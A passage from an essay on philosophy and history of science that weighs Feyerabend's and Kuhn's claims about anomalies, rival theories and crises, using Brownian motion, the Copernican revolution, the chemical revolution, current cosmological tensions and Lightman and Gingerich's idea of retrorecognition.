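Feyerabend's critics objected that the French physicist Louis Georges Gouy had reached the right conclusion well before Einstein. From 1888 Gouy looked for an outside cause of Brownian motion. He found that vibration, light and magnetism made no difference, and concluded that the motion went on in a closed system and contradicted the second law.

Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, used these experiments to argue that scientists could justify, without relying on a rival theory, a description of the motion that directly refutes thermodynamics. Laymon agreed with Feyerabend that the observations alone do not settle how to describe the motion. A microscope shows a grain moving, but it doesn't show that the water's heat is moving it. A successful rival gives the refuting description further support, in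 part by showing how the fit with experiment could be improved.

Couvalis (1988), in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion*, replied that the second law was not refuted until experiments had confirmed the kinetic theory's predictions, and that it could not have been refuted unless some rival theory had succeeded in this way. However many causes Gouy ruled out, an unknown source of energy might have been driving the particles. Sirtes and Oberheim add that Gouy reached his conclusion before the discovery of X-rays. Radium is perhaps a better example. Nobody in 1888 could have listed radioactivity among the causes to rule out, but within fifteen years of Gouy's first paper, physicists were measuring the heat that radium gives off continuously with no visible source of energy.

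This is the Duhem problem again, with "there is no hidden source of energy" as the auxiliary assumption. Couvalis is right that Gouy had not proved this assumption. But rejecting a theory need not wait for proof, as Kline argued, and Gouy's case was not weak. The motion occurred in every kind of material and did not die away. Perrin mentioned that it occurs even in droplets trapped inside quartz for thousands of years. A hidden source would have had to be present in all these materials and last that long.

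Sirtes and Oberheim point out that Gouy was already a fervent atomist. He used models of random motion like James Clerk Maxwell's, and they think he was so confident that he had excluded every other cause only because he believed in atoms. His experiments did not convert the energeticists. The most widely accepted explanation was still that small currents in the liquid moved the particles, which is compatible with the second law.

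This is good evidence about who found the experiments convincing, but it doesn't show that anyone had to believe in atoms to see why the experiments mattered. Belief in atoms may have led people to an argument that doesn't depend on it. Poincaré is a better test because he had not taken sides. In a lecture at St Louis in 1904, he described Gouy's work and said that under the microscope one could watch heat turning into motion, contrary to the second law. He also said that nothing yet proved that the principles of thermodynamics would not emerge "victorious and intact". So an undecided scientist could see before Einstein's prediction that the motion threatened the law, though he did not regard the law as refuted.

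### Whether Popper could accept the argument

Feyerabend's argument seems to be a problem for Popper, who thought a single reproducible effect was enough to refute a theory. If a theory's own predictions cannot always expose its errors, testing one theory at a time against the facts is not enough.

But Popper had said something similar. In 1962 Feyerabend credited Popper's lectures of 1948 and 1952 with the point that refuting a theory requires at least one other theory, which may be part of the background knowledge people use without stating it. Gillies (2023), in *Feyerabend's Criticisms of Kuhn*, also cites a 2015 article by Karim Bschir, who traces the argument to Popper's paper "The Aim of Science". Popper observed in that paper that Newton's theory explained the laws of Kepler and Galileo and also corrected them. People could understand the particular ways in which those laws fail only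 once they had Newton's theory. Bschir concludes that the idea is compatible with Popper's philosophy and even completes it.

This seems right about Popper's advice to scientists. He wanted them to test theories as severely as possible, so if some of the most severe tests come from rivals, he had good reason to want rivals. It is harder to reconcile with his account of refutation. He could say that Perrin's measurements were the reproducible effect that refuted the second law, and that the kinetic theory had merely helped people find it. But the measurements count against the law only if heat moves the grains, and the main reason for believing that was the kinetic theory's success. Popper would therefore have to treat part of a rival theory as background knowledge. He allowed this, but it makes refutation depend more on rivals than his simpler statements suggest.

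### What the example establishes

Feyerabend asked two questions about Brownian motion. The first was whether people could have seen that it was relevant to the second law. He said that we do not know, but guessed that without the kinetic theory physicists would have regarded the motion as an oddity. The second was whether they could have shown that it refuted the law. He said they could not, because the necessary measurements were "beyond experimental possibilities".

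Feyerabend's guess about relevance is plausible but hard to check. Sirtes and Oberheim think it no coincidence that sixty years passed between Brown's work and Gouy's, and that Gouy reached his conclusion only after Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann had developed the kinetic theory. But for more than twenty of those years there was no second law for the motion to contradict, and the kinetic theory of gases was developing rapidly within about a decade of the law. Physicists had the law without the rival theory for hardly any time, so the dates can't show what they would have noticed without it.

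The claim that a direct refutation was impossible is too strong if it means impossible in principle. In 2010 physicists in Texas measured the instantaneous velocity of a glass bead jiggling in air, which Einstein had thought nobody would be able to do. Physicists also did not have to measure the heat if they could show that the grain had no other source of energy, and Gouy had gone some way towards showing this.

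In practice, the rival made a very large difference. In 1904 a defender of the strict law could blame currents, electrical effects or an unknown source of energy, and nobody could check every possibility. After Perrin's work this was no longer reasonable. An unknown source of energy might explain why the grains moved, but there was no reason for it to move them by just the distances that gave the same value of N as the viscosity of gases. The kinetic theory predicted those distances precisely, and the success of that prediction made the other explanations improbable all at once. Without the theory, physicists might still have given up the strict law after decades of ruling out causes, but there is no sign that they were about to do so in 1905.

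So in practice, physicists needed a rival theory to settle the matter. This is weaker than Feyerabend's general claim that both relevance and refutation depend on other theories. He called the example typical of that claim, though he had just admitted that he did not know whether relevance depended on a rival in this case. Gillies reports John Preston's count of eleven occasions on which Feyerabend used Brownian motion, but repeating an example does not show that it is typical. Preston also complains that Feyerabend never gave its history in detail. Mercury's orbit was different, because astronomers could compare it with an exact prediction from Newton's theory, whereas the accepted theory gave physicists nothing they could usefully compare with the Brownian motion of a single grain.

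### Which rivals are worth developing

Feyerabend wanted scientists to compare their theories with almost anything, including myths and the account of creation in Genesis. The case of Brownian motion doesn't support such a broad recommendation. Physicists could use the kinetic theory to expose the fault in the second law because they had spent decades making the theory precise enough to predict distances they could measure under a microscope. A rival without that kind of detail might have encouraged people to doubt the law, but Perrin could not have used it to work out what to measure.

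The example does support Feyerabend's view that scientists should keep working on a struggling rival. If physicists had dropped the kinetic theory over the specific heats that troubled Maxwell, they would have lost the theory that led to Einstein's prediction. Chang proposes a compromise in which several groups each pursue their own approach with the discipline of Kuhn's normal science while interacting with the others. The history fits this fairly well, since the people who improved the kinetic theory were mostly solving its puzzles, while others did the same for thermodynamics.

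This kind of compromise requires the groups to survive. Gillies imagines a field with three theories that fit the evidence about equally well, where supporters of one control the jobs, grants and journals. After some years only that theory has any supporters left, and the field looks like normal science. If Feyerabend is even partly right, then in losing the other two theories the field may also have lost the tests that would have shown what was wrong with the surviving one. Its members could then take the lack of contrary evidence as a sign that they had chosen well.

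## Whether crises have come before revolutions

Unlike Feyerabend, Kuhn thought scientists could safely wait for a crisis before developing rival theories. By 1969 he claimed only that a crisis usually comes before a revolution, but even this weaker claim needs historical support. His best-known example of such a crisis was astronomy before Copernicus.

### Kuhn's evidence for a crisis in astronomy

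Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, held that the earth stands still at the centre of the universe. In his system, each planet moves around a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle. The centre of the larger circle is a little way from the earth, and the epicycle's centre moves at a steady rate only as seen from another point, called the equant. With the right sizes and speeds, these circles reproduce the planets' motions fairly well, including their apparent backward motion. In *De revolutionibus* (1543), Nicolaus Copernicus proposed instead that the earth and the other planets go around the sun.

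Kuhn called the state of Ptolemy's astronomy before Copernicus a scandal. In his account, astronomers could always remove a discrepancy by adjusting the system's circles, but this tended to produce a new one elsewhere. Over the centuries, the system's complexity therefore grew much faster than its accuracy.

Kuhn cited several people who had noticed the problems with Ptolemaic astronomy. Alfonso X of Castile, who paid for a new set of astronomical tables in the thirteenth century, supposedly said that he could have given God some good advice at the Creation. Domenico da Novara, with whom Copernicus worked in Bologna, thought that such a cumbersome and inaccurate system could not be true of nature. Copernicus complained in his preface that astronomers could not agree on the length of the year. He compared them to an artist who copies hands, feet and a head from different models and ends up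 with a monster.

Alfonso is a poor witness to a sixteenth-century crisis, since he died in 1284 and astronomers were still using the tables named after him more than 250 years later. Copernicus is more reliable about his own reasons than about other people's doubts, because he was defending a theory that he expected many readers to dislike. Kuhn also remarks that most earlier astronomers had seen only puzzles in the discrepancies in Ptolemy's system, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that more and more of Europe's best astronomers recognised that the paradigm was failing.

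### What the old tables contain

In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, the historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich (1975) looked for signs of the crisis in the ephemerides that astronomers used, which are tables of the planets' predicted positions for each day. Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful maker of such tables in the early sixteenth century, based his on Ptolemy. Johannes Stadius was the first to base a major ephemeris on Copernicus. Gingerich worked out the errors in both by comparing them with modern calculations of the planets' actual positions.

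Ptolemaic and Copernican predictions had errors of about the same size. Ptolemaic predictions for Mars were sometimes wrong by as much as 5 degrees, roughly ten times the width of the full moon. In 1625 the Copernican tables were also wrong about Mars by nearly 5 degrees, as Johannes Kepler complained. So if Ptolemaic astronomy was a scandal because of its bad predictions, Copernicus had done little to improve the situation.

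Gingerich also examined the common story that astronomers had piled epicycles on epicycles. The 1969 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* said that by Alfonso's time each planet had between 40 and 60 epicycles. Other writers contrasted 80 circles in Ptolemy's system with 34 in Copernicus's. When Gingerich counted only the circles needed for the motions of the sun, moon and planets along the zodiac, he found 15 for Ptolemy and 18 for Copernicus.

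To find out whether later astronomers had added epicycles, Gingerich recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, which Alfonso had paid for. They gave Mars, Jupiter and Saturn a single epicycle each, and almost all the numbers were Ptolemy's. Gingerich used the tables to generate daily positions for three centuries. These agreed so closely with Stoeffler's that Stoeffler must have used the same simple system. There are almost no recorded observations from before 1450, so astronomers had little reason to add epicycles. Even Regiomontanus, the leading astronomer of the 1460s, seemed to Gingerich barely able to understand Ptolemy and hardly able to improve on him.

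Gingerich read the remark about the monster differently from Kuhn. In Ptolemy's system, doubling the size of all of one planet's circles doesn't change where the planet appears in the sky, so the system doesn't fix the planets' relative distances. In Copernicus's system, each planet's apparent motion partly reflects the earth's own orbit, so the earth's orbit provides a common scale for the other planets' orbits. Gingerich thought that this unity attracted Copernicus. If its absence from Ptolemy's system was a crisis, the crisis had existed since about AD 150.

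Gingerich suggested that printing had a lot to do with when Copernicus's theory appeared, because Copernicus could own and annotate books that earlier astronomers would have struggled to find. He also allowed that one technical problem had spurred Copernicus on. This was precession, the slow drift of the equinoxes against the stars, which affects the length of the year. But he saw no reason why studying precession should lead anyone to put the sun at the centre.

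### Tycho's comparisons

The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe compared the two systems with the sky for most of his life. He made his first recorded comparison on 1 May 1564, when he was seventeen, using the ephemeris of Stadius and a Ptolemaic one by Giovanni Battista Carello. An essay in the journal Inference gives the positions, from which these errors follow:

| Planet | Error in Stadius (Copernican) | Error in Carello (Ptolemaic) |
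|---|---|---|
| Venus | 2°6′ | 0°57′ |
| Mars | 1°8′ | 2°40′ |
| Jupiter | 1°30′ | 2°10′ |
| Saturn | 2°24′ | 0°7′ |
| Average | 1°47′ | 1°29′ |

Each ephemeris was more accurate for two of the planets, and the Ptolemaic one was slightly more accurate on average. Tycho recorded the observed positions only to the nearest degree, so the small error for Saturn may be partly luck. But either set of tables could put a planet several moon-widths from its true position.

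Tycho went on making such comparisons until 1601, and Inference counts the results. For the longitudes of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn (their positions along the zodiac), the Copernican prediction was closer in 116 of 148 cases, often by more than a degree. For the same planets' latitudes (their distances above or below the sun's yearly path), the Ptolemaic prediction was closer in 84 of 132. Across all longitudes and latitudes, including those of the sun, the moon and the inner planets, the Copernican prediction was closer in 248 cases and the Ptolemaic in 240, with 11 ties.

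The essay concludes that astronomers had a good observational reason to prefer Copernicus. That is fair for the longitudes of the outer planets, which mattered greatly to astrologers, and it corrects Kuhn's claim that Copernicus hardly improved on Ptolemy's predictions. But the count depends heavily on which objects Tycho happened to observe, and many of the comparisons come from runs of nearby nights. On 10 August 1593, the Ptolemaic prediction for Mars was more than 5 degrees too far ahead and the Copernican one more than 4 degrees too far behind. For the sun, on which the calendar depends, Ptolemy's tables were closer in 54 of 73 cases.

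None of this could have influenced astronomers before 1543, because they had no Copernican tables to compare with Ptolemy's. Tycho's figures help explain why people accepted the new theory, but evidence of a crisis before Copernicus would have to come from what astronomers thought of the old one. The figures also show how much error a community could tolerate. In some years, anyone with a Ptolemaic ephemeris could have seen that Mars was not where the tables put it, yet astronomers went on printing and buying them.

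### Griffiths's defence of Kuhn

Griffiths argued in *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?* (1988) that most of Gingerich's evidence concerns how good Copernicus's system was, not whether Ptolemy's was in crisis. Astronomers could have been desperate to replace Ptolemy's system even if the replacement had similar problems. Copernicus may have thought his system had more potential to improve, even though its first predictions were no better and it needed three more circles.

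Griffiths replied that Gingerich had attacked the wrong writer over the piling up of epicycles. The astronomer Gérard de Vaucouleurs had said that the number of circles kept growing, but Kuhn wrote only of adjustments to the circles. The Alfonsine Tables had also added some complexity by including trepidation, a supposed wobble in the precession of the equinoxes.

Griffiths also pointed out that Copernicus complained about two schools, one that used epicycles and one that used only homocentric spheres, all centred on the earth. Girolamo Fracastoro's version of the second system needed 79 spheres. So the confusion Copernicus described might have been real even if Ptolemy's followers had not changed his system.

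The reply about accuracy is correct, because Gingerich's finding that Copernicus did not cure the errors doesn't show that they had worried nobody. But the reply about complexity fails. Besides counting circles, Gingerich found that the tables still used Ptolemy's arrangement and nearly all of his numbers, so there had been hardly any adjustments of the kind Kuhn described. One exception, trepidation, concerns the slow drift of the whole sky, not the planets' individual motions. Fracastoro's 79 spheres also came too late, since he published them in 1538 and Copernicus had written a first sketch of his sun-centred system by about 1514.

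Griffiths conceded that Kuhn never named the astronomers who had made the system more complicated, and that the history Kuhn referred readers to, by J. L. E. Dreyer, doesn't clearly support him. Dreyer reported that attempts to improve on Ptolemy had failed and that European astronomers left his theory much as it was. Griffiths added in a note that historians now credit the Maragha school, a group of astronomers in medieval Persia, with real advances that Copernicus may have known about. These astronomers had long tried to do without the equant, which gives Kuhn some support. But they objected to it mainly because it broke the rule that heavenly motions should be uniform, and they worked centuries before Copernicus.

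Gingerich is therefore more convincing than Kuhn on whether repeated repairs had made Ptolemy's system worse. The remaining case for a crisis is weaker. Astronomers could not settle the length of the year, the Church wanted a better calendar, and at least two able astronomers in Bologna disliked Ptolemy's system. These were real anomalies and dissatisfaction, but there is little sign that astronomers as a whole had lost confidence in the system.

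### Chemistry and DNA

The chemical revolution certainly involved a crisis, but it may have come after the new theory. Most chemists in the mid-eighteenth century believed that things burn because they contain a substance called phlogiston, which escapes as they burn. They thought that metals also lose phlogiston when roasted, yet roasted metals weigh more than before. Antoine Lavoisier came to explain that in both burning and roasting, the material combines with part of the air, which he later named oxygen.

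Kuhn thought the crisis had begun by the early 1770s, citing the gain in weight and the number of versions of the phlogiston theory. But in *The Response to Crisis* he admitted that Lavoisier had acted very early. Lavoisier deposited a sealed note about his idea with the French Academy less than a year after the first thorough study of the weights. Joseph Priestley's work on gases, which in Kuhn's view revealed how serious the crisis was, came out only later. Kuhn suggested that a minor breakdown had been enough to lead one person, largely unconsciously, to a new way of looking at the field.

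Blumenthal (2013), in *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, puts the crisis more than ten years later. In 1774 Lavoisier disagreed only slightly with the phlogiston theory and was on good terms with other French chemists. In 1777 he wrote that if he could explain burning without phlogiston, the old theory would be shaken to its foundations. His colleagues became cooler towards him, but there was no open fight. News of the composition of water in 1783 allowed him to complete his theory, and in 1785 he attacked phlogiston as imaginary. French chemists in general felt that there was a crisis, and divided into opposing camps, only after that attack.

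Blumenthal adds that Priestley's publications contain no hint of a crisis and that he remained the most committed defender of phlogiston. The variety of phlogiston theories does not show that chemists were losing confidence either, since the theory had existed in many versions from early on. Antoine Fourcroy, who worked with Lavoisier, recalled that Lavoisier had been alone in his opinion between 1777 and 1785. Fourcroy may have exaggerated, as he wrote this after the new theory had won.

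The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene reached the opposite conclusion in *Thomas Kuhn and the chemical revolution* (2008), that Kuhn's description fits the episode "extraordinarily well". He dated the crisis to the mid-1770s because of the gain in weight. But Kuhn had said that chemists could adjust the phlogiston theory to allow for it, and they did. A defender of Kuhn can still say that a crisis may exist before people admit it, but one brilliant dissenter isn't enough to show that there was a crisis.

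If Blumenthal is right, the rival theory caused the crisis. Chemists had known for years that metals gain weight when roasted, and it had not much worried them. They began to doubt phlogiston when somebody offered them a complete alternative. This reverses Kuhn's order but supports his view that scientists give up a theory only when they have another.

James Watson and Francis Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA in 1953 is a common example of a great change in science without a crisis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody had expected the double helix, but that it immediately suggested how cells copy genetic information and had enormous consequences for biology. Kuhn could reply that this was not a revolution in his sense, because biologists had no well-developed theory of copying for the double helix to overthrow. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim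 that crises come before revolutions less interesting, because many of the biggest changes in science would then happen without either one.

### A systematic test

A few famous episodes can't show what usually happens, particularly when Kuhn chose them himself. In the 1980s Larry Laudan and several colleagues tried to test his claims, and those of his critics, more systematically. Their *Scientific Change* (1986) lists well over two hundred separate claims from the writings of Kuhn, Lakatos, Feyerabend, Laudan and others, each with page references. It replaces each writer's special vocabulary with neutral terms, so that "paradigm" and "research programme" both become "guiding assumptions". Some of the claims contradict others. For example, it lists Kuhn as believing that competition between sets of guiding assumptions is exceptional, and his critics as believing that it is normal.

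The list includes versions of all four claims about anomalies and rivals:

| Claim | Version in the list | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Scientists will put up with unsolved difficulties for years | Kuhn and others |
| Crisis | Scientists introduce new guiding assumptions only after doubts have arisen about the old ones | Kuhn |
| Replacement | Scientists never reject guiding assumptions unless they have an alternative available | Kuhn, Lakatos, Laudan, Feyerabend |
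| Recognition | Scientists can often find a theory's difficulties only by developing a rival | Feyerabend |

Historians and philosophers then compared selected claims with particular episodes. *Scrutinizing Science* (Donovan, Laudan and Laudan, 1988) presents the results in sixteen case studies, including ones on Galileo, Newton's ether and the chemical revolution. The editors concluded that large sets of guiding assumptions exist and are important in the physical sciences. But they found no basis for the idea that anomalies are insignificant, or for the special importance of successful new predictions, on which Lakatos's standard depends.

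Kuhn thought that scientists tolerate most anomalies, which is compatible with their taking some very seriously, so the result about anomalies is less damaging to his account than it sounds. Carleton Perrin's chapter on the chemical revolution is more damaging. Blumenthal read it as showing that the sense of crisis followed Lavoisier's attack of 1785. This is one clear case in which the rival theory came before the crisis, but a single case is weak evidence of how often that happens.

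Critics doubted that the project could test anyone's theory of science. Cushing (1989), in *The justification and selection of scientific theories*, liked the general idea but questioned the value of confirming or refuting large numbers of separate claims taken from a "massive list". The claims belonged to larger accounts, and it was unclear how refuting one should affect the rest. For example, in the list's version of the crisis claim, scientists introduce new assumptions "only" after doubts have arisen, so a single exception refutes it. Perrin's case therefore refutes that version, but not the weaker one that Kuhn had held since 1969.

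Perry (2022), in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, summarises other objections from the philosopher Thomas Nickles. Nickles objected that taking the claims out of their original settings ignored what their authors were trying to do. He also thought that useful scientific methods nearly always depend on context and subject, so searching for general laws of scientific change might be a mistake from the start. Perry adds that all the cases came from the physical sciences and that each had a single author, so nobody could see whether another historian would have reached the same verdict.

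Hull, in *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science* (1992), agreed that case studies are weak evidence. They can refute a universal claim in principle, but in practice somebody can always object to how the historian described the case. Most claims about science also include a "usually" or an "often", and testing those requires systematic studies, preferably with numbers. Still, Hull wanted people to keep trying to test them. Warm-blooded predators need far more prey than cold-blooded ones, so biologists who wondered whether dinosaurs were warm-blooded looked at the proportions of predators and prey among fossils. The measure was crude, but they could improve it.

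A similar study of crises would have to include theories that survived. Suppose a historian finds that bakers quarrelled about the warmth theory on eight of ten streets where they later gave it up. If bakers also quarrelled on eight of ten streets where they kept the theory, the quarrels would not help explain why the other bakers gave it up. The historian would also need to judge how bad the quarrels were without knowing on which streets the bakers gave up the theory.

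Historians also can't easily say whether a crisis came before a revolution or was part of it when the revolution has no clear beginning. Kuhn's revolutions take a generation or two, but Klein (2016) argues in *Abgesang on Kuhn's "Revolutions"* that the changes in astronomy and chemistry took a century or more. Astronomers doubted parts of Ptolemy's system long before Copernicus, and Kepler's ellipses came more than sixty years after *De revolutionibus*. In chemistry, many of the concepts and methods once credited to Lavoisier were already in common use by about 1750.

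### Cosmology before anyone knows the outcome

One way to avoid hindsight is to study an ongoing dispute. The standard model of cosmology describes a universe that obeys Einstein's general relativity and contains ordinary matter, invisible dark matter and dark energy. In this model, dark energy has a constant density and makes the universe expand faster and faster.

The Hubble constant is the rate at which the universe is expanding now. Cosmologists can calculate it by fitting the standard model to the cosmic microwave background, which is radiation left over from the early universe. They can also measure it more directly, from the distances of galaxies and the speeds at which they recede. Data from the European satellite Planck gave 67.4 ± 0.5 kilometres per second for every megaparsec of distance (about 3.3 million light years). In 2022 a team led by Adam Riess measured 73.0 ± 1.0. To see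 how serious the gap is, divide it by the combined error:

> (73.0 − 67.4) / √(1.0² + 0.5²) ≈ 5

If both error estimates are right and the errors follow a bell curve, a gap of five standard errors would occur by chance less than once in a million. In October 2025 a large group combining many ways of measuring distance obtained 73.5 ± 0.8, about seven standard errors from the latest figure based on the microwave background. But Wendy Freedman's team, using the James Webb Space Telescope, found about 70.4 with an uncertainty of nearly 2, a result compatible with either value.

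Some evidence also suggests that dark energy is not constant. In March 2025 the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported that its data fit better if dark energy has been weakening. When the team added measurements of the microwave background and exploding stars, the combined data favoured changing dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard errors, depending on the catalogue of exploding stars used. Later that year, astronomers recalibrated the catalogue that had given the highest figure, which reduced that figure to 3.2.

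Cosmologists usually call these discrepancies "tensions", but some have used Kuhn's word, "crisis". At a meeting in California in 2019, the particle physicist David Gross said that people in his field would call the Hubble discrepancy a crisis. That year, Eleonora Di Valentino, Alessandro Melchiorri and Joseph Silk used the phrase "possible crisis for cosmology" in the title of a published paper on a different discrepancy.

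Cosmology shows some of Kuhn's symptoms of crisis. Theorists have proposed dozens of ways to close the Hubble gap. In one, an extra kind of dark energy briefly sped up the expansion of the early universe. Most of these proposals keep general relativity and dark matter and change one ingredient, and none had won general support by the end of 2025. Weakening dark energy doesn't solve the problem either, because it tends to lower the calculated expansion rate, which widens the gap. Most cosmologists were still using the standard model in their everyday work. By Kuhn's description, cosmology seems to have a serious anomaly and the beginnings of a crisis, but few people in the field have lost confidence in the paradigm as a whole.

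Cosmologists noticed the Hubble discrepancy without a rival theory, by comparing a precise prediction with a precise measurement. The evidence for changing dark energy depends more on an alternative, because its strength is usually measured by how much better a second model, in which dark energy can change, fits the data. But that model only adds two parameters to the old one, and cosmologists could write it down without a theory of why dark energy would change.

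### The muon's lost anomaly

Particle physicists recently had a discrepancy of about the same statistical size as the one in Riess's measurement. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, behaves like a tiny magnet. In the simplest theory its magnetic strength, g, is exactly 2, but other particles that briefly appear and disappear around it make g slightly larger. Physicists compare predictions and measurements of (g − 2)/2, given here in units of one hundred-billionth:

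| | Prediction | Measurement | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 measurement, 2020 prediction | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 116,592,059 ± 22 | about 250 | about 5 |
| 2025 measurement and prediction | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 116,592,072 ± 15 | about 40 | 0.6 |

For several years many physicists hoped that the gap was a sign of unknown particles. The gap closed because the prediction rose by more than 200 units, while the measurement hardly moved. A gap of 40 units would have been less than one standard error even with the old uncertainty, so the larger uncertainty in the new prediction does not explain the change.

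The hardest part of the prediction is the effect of particles that interact through the strong nuclear force. In 2020 theorists calculated this effect from data on collisions between electrons and their antiparticles. But a new collision experiment disagreed with the older ones, and in 2025 the theorists instead used values that other groups had calculated on supercomputers directly from the theory of the strong force. The standard model of particle physics did not change. The episode resembles Clairaut's work on the moon, except that the theorists had not yet explained why the collision experiments disagreed.

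A gap of five standard errors can therefore disappear without any change of theory, so cosmologists can tell little from the size of their gap about whether it will disappear too. It helps more to look for possible sources of error. Measurements of the microwave background from different instruments agree on the low value of the Hubble constant, so many cosmologists have looked for errors in the distance measurements. Separate errors in several methods would be unlikely to raise all the results by the same amount. But many of the methods use the same nearby galaxies to set their scale, and an error in that step would affect all of them.

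## Whether facts are seen as anomalies before a new theory explains them

Some facts that later counted heavily against an accepted theory had never conflicted with any of its predictions, unlike the gap in the Hubble constant. In *When Do Anomalies Begin?* (1992), the physicist Alan Lightman and Owen Gingerich, the historian who found so little sign of a crisis before Copernicus, argued that scientists recognise some anomalies only after a new theory has explained them. They called this "retrorecognition". Apart from Feyerabend's example of Brownian motion, their article is the main historical evidence for the recognition claim.

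They described a pattern with three steps:

1. Scientists observe a fact while they hold an accepted theory.
2. The theory gives no reason for the fact, but scientists ignore it, treat it as a given property of the world, or simply postulate it.
3. A new theory gives a compelling reason for the fact, and scientists now see that it had been an anomaly for the old theory.

Lightman and Gingerich connected retrorecognition with Aristotle's distinction between knowing that something is so (a bare fact) and knowing why it is so (a reasoned fact). A new theory turns a bare fact into a reasoned one, and people notice only then that the old theory had not explained it.

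### The planets and the sun

Mars, Jupiter and Saturn seem to move backwards only around opposition, when they are opposite the sun in the sky. Mars is also brightest then, so it is presumably nearest to Earth.

In Copernicus's system this has to happen. The earth is nearest to an outer planet when it passes between that planet and the sun, and the planet seems to go backwards because the earth is overtaking it. In Ptolemy's system, a planet goes backwards when it is at the perigee of its epicycle, the point nearest the earth, and nothing in the geometry connects that point with the sun. Ptolemy had to give each planet exactly the right speed. Perigee and opposition keep coinciding only if

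> a + b = the sun's average daily motion

Here a is the average daily motion of the epicycle's centre around the earth, and b is the planet's daily motion around the epicycle, measured from the line that joins the earth to the epicycle's centre. In degrees per day, the modern values are:

| Planet | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 0.5240 | 0.4616 | 0.9856 |
| Jupiter | 0.0831 | 0.9025 | 0.9856 |
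| Saturn | 0.0335 | 0.9521 | 0.9856 |

The sun's average motion is also 0.9856 degrees per day. Besides having the right speeds, all three planets had to start from the right places.

Astronomers before Copernicus knew about the coincidence, because the Alfonsine Tables used it, but they rarely mentioned it. Gemma Frisius, a mathematician in the Low Countries, listed it among the absurdities of Ptolemy's system in a letter published with his pupil Stadius's tables. He wrote that Ptolemy merely assumed the coincidence, while Copernicus's hypotheses explained it. He already knew the rival theory by then, and Hallyn, in *Gemma Frisius*, describes him as a convinced Copernican in 1555. According to the history website MacTutor's *Gemma Frisius on Copernicus and Ptolemy*, he also attacked the old astronomy for its errors about Mercury and the spring equinox, which were ordinary failed predictions.

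Lightman and Gingerich say that nobody before Gemma, not even Copernicus, remarked on how odd Ptolemy's assumption was. This is a little unfair to Copernicus, who wrote in 1543 that the outer planets are always nearest the earth at opposition, called this well known, and took it as evidence that they circle the sun. Before Copernicus, Georg Peuerbach believed that the sun controlled the planets' motions, according to MacTutor, but he went on teaching Ptolemy's system, and his lectures on it were printed from 1472.

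### Failed predictions and unexplained coincidences

Anyone who compares a theory's prediction with a measurement can see when the two differ, but an unexplained coincidence doesn't contradict the theory. Ptolemy's theory allowed the planets to have any speeds, and astronomers chose the speeds that matched their observations. A goodness-of-fit test would not have identified a coincidence among those speeds as a fault, however inaccurate the astronomers' tables were in other ways.

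For the bakers, dough that rises in a cold cellar is a failed prediction of the warmth theory. The smell of beer is an unexplained coincidence, because the theory does not predict any other smell.

A coincidence looks suspicious only to someone who thinks things could easily have been otherwise. Suppose each of the three outer planets could have been anywhere on its epicycle at opposition, with every position equally likely. The chance that a given planet is within 5 degrees of perigee is 10/360, or 1 in 36, so the chance for all three is 1 in 46,656. A follower of Ptolemy could have done this calculation without having heard of Copernicus. But it assumes the positions were due to chance, and someone who believed God had arranged the heavens had no reason to accept that.

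### Continents and misplaced animals

The coasts of South America and Africa look like neighbouring pieces of a jigsaw. Lightman and Gingerich think that people could have noticed this by the early seventeenth century, when they had maps of the Atlantic. Francis Bacon, who often gets the credit, was probably comparing two western coasts. Around 1800 the German naturalist Alexander von Humboldt proposed that the lands around the Atlantic had once formed a single mass. Half a century later Antonio Snider-Pellegrini argued the same, using fossils as well as the coastlines, and in 1881 Osmond Fisher suggested a geological mechanism. Few scientists took these proposals seriously.

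Alfred Wegener made a much more careful case for continental drift in 1912, but the idea remained highly controversial until the mid-1960s, when patterns of magnetism in the rocks of the ocean floor became convincing evidence for it. The theory of plate tectonics then explained how continents could move. Lightman and Gingerich say that until then most geologists regarded the matching coasts as a curiosity, "scarcely even a puzzle".

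This case supports the recognition claim less than it seems to. Humboldt thought the match needed an explanation, and proposed joined continents to explain it. After 1912 geologists had a well-developed rival theory, and most of them still did not count the match against their own theory. They changed their minds when they had a believable mechanism and a different kind of evidence, so they had lacked a rival they could believe.

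Wegener also found a way to check whether the match was an accident. He compared the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper, where one can match the edges and then see whether the lines of print run across the tear. In this comparison, the lines of print stand for the rocks and fossils on the two coasts.

The biological case concerns animals that seem badly suited to where they live. Most naturalists before Charles Darwin believed that a creator had fitted each species to its surroundings, so they expected good fits and found plenty. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin listed poor fits. Upland geese have webbed feet but rarely go near water. A cave rat has large, lustrous eyes but is blind. Many oceanic islands have no native frogs, although frogs taken to Madeira, the Azores and Mauritius multiplied until they became a nuisance. Natural selection accounts for both good and poor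 fits, because animals inherit traits that suited their ancestors but may since have moved or changed their habits.

Some of these misfits are close to failed predictions. Anyone who thought a creator had stocked each place with suitable animals should have expected frogs where frogs would thrive. But defenders of this belief were not committed to any particular degree of fit, and they could always suppose that the creator had some unknown purpose.

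Lightman and Gingerich say that nobody recognised the misfits as anomalies before Darwin's theory. But the older writers they quote, John Ray and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, were praising good design, and they quote nobody who looked at a misfit and thought it unimportant. Darwin supposed that believers in separate creation must sometimes have been surprised by misfits. The naturalist Buffon pointed out in 1755 that pigs have side toes with perfectly formed bones that are of no use to them. This case is therefore poor evidence that people needed natural selection to see the problem.

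### The two kinds of mass

In Newton's physics, a body's inertial mass (mᵢ) is its resistance to acceleration, and its gravitational mass (m_g) determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Where gravity has strength g, a falling body's acceleration a follows from

> mᵢ × a = m_g × g, so a = (m_g / mᵢ) × g

All bodies fall at the same rate only if the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass is the same for all of them. Newton's laws of motion do not require this. The corresponding ratio for electrical forces, charge to mass, varies from one body to another.

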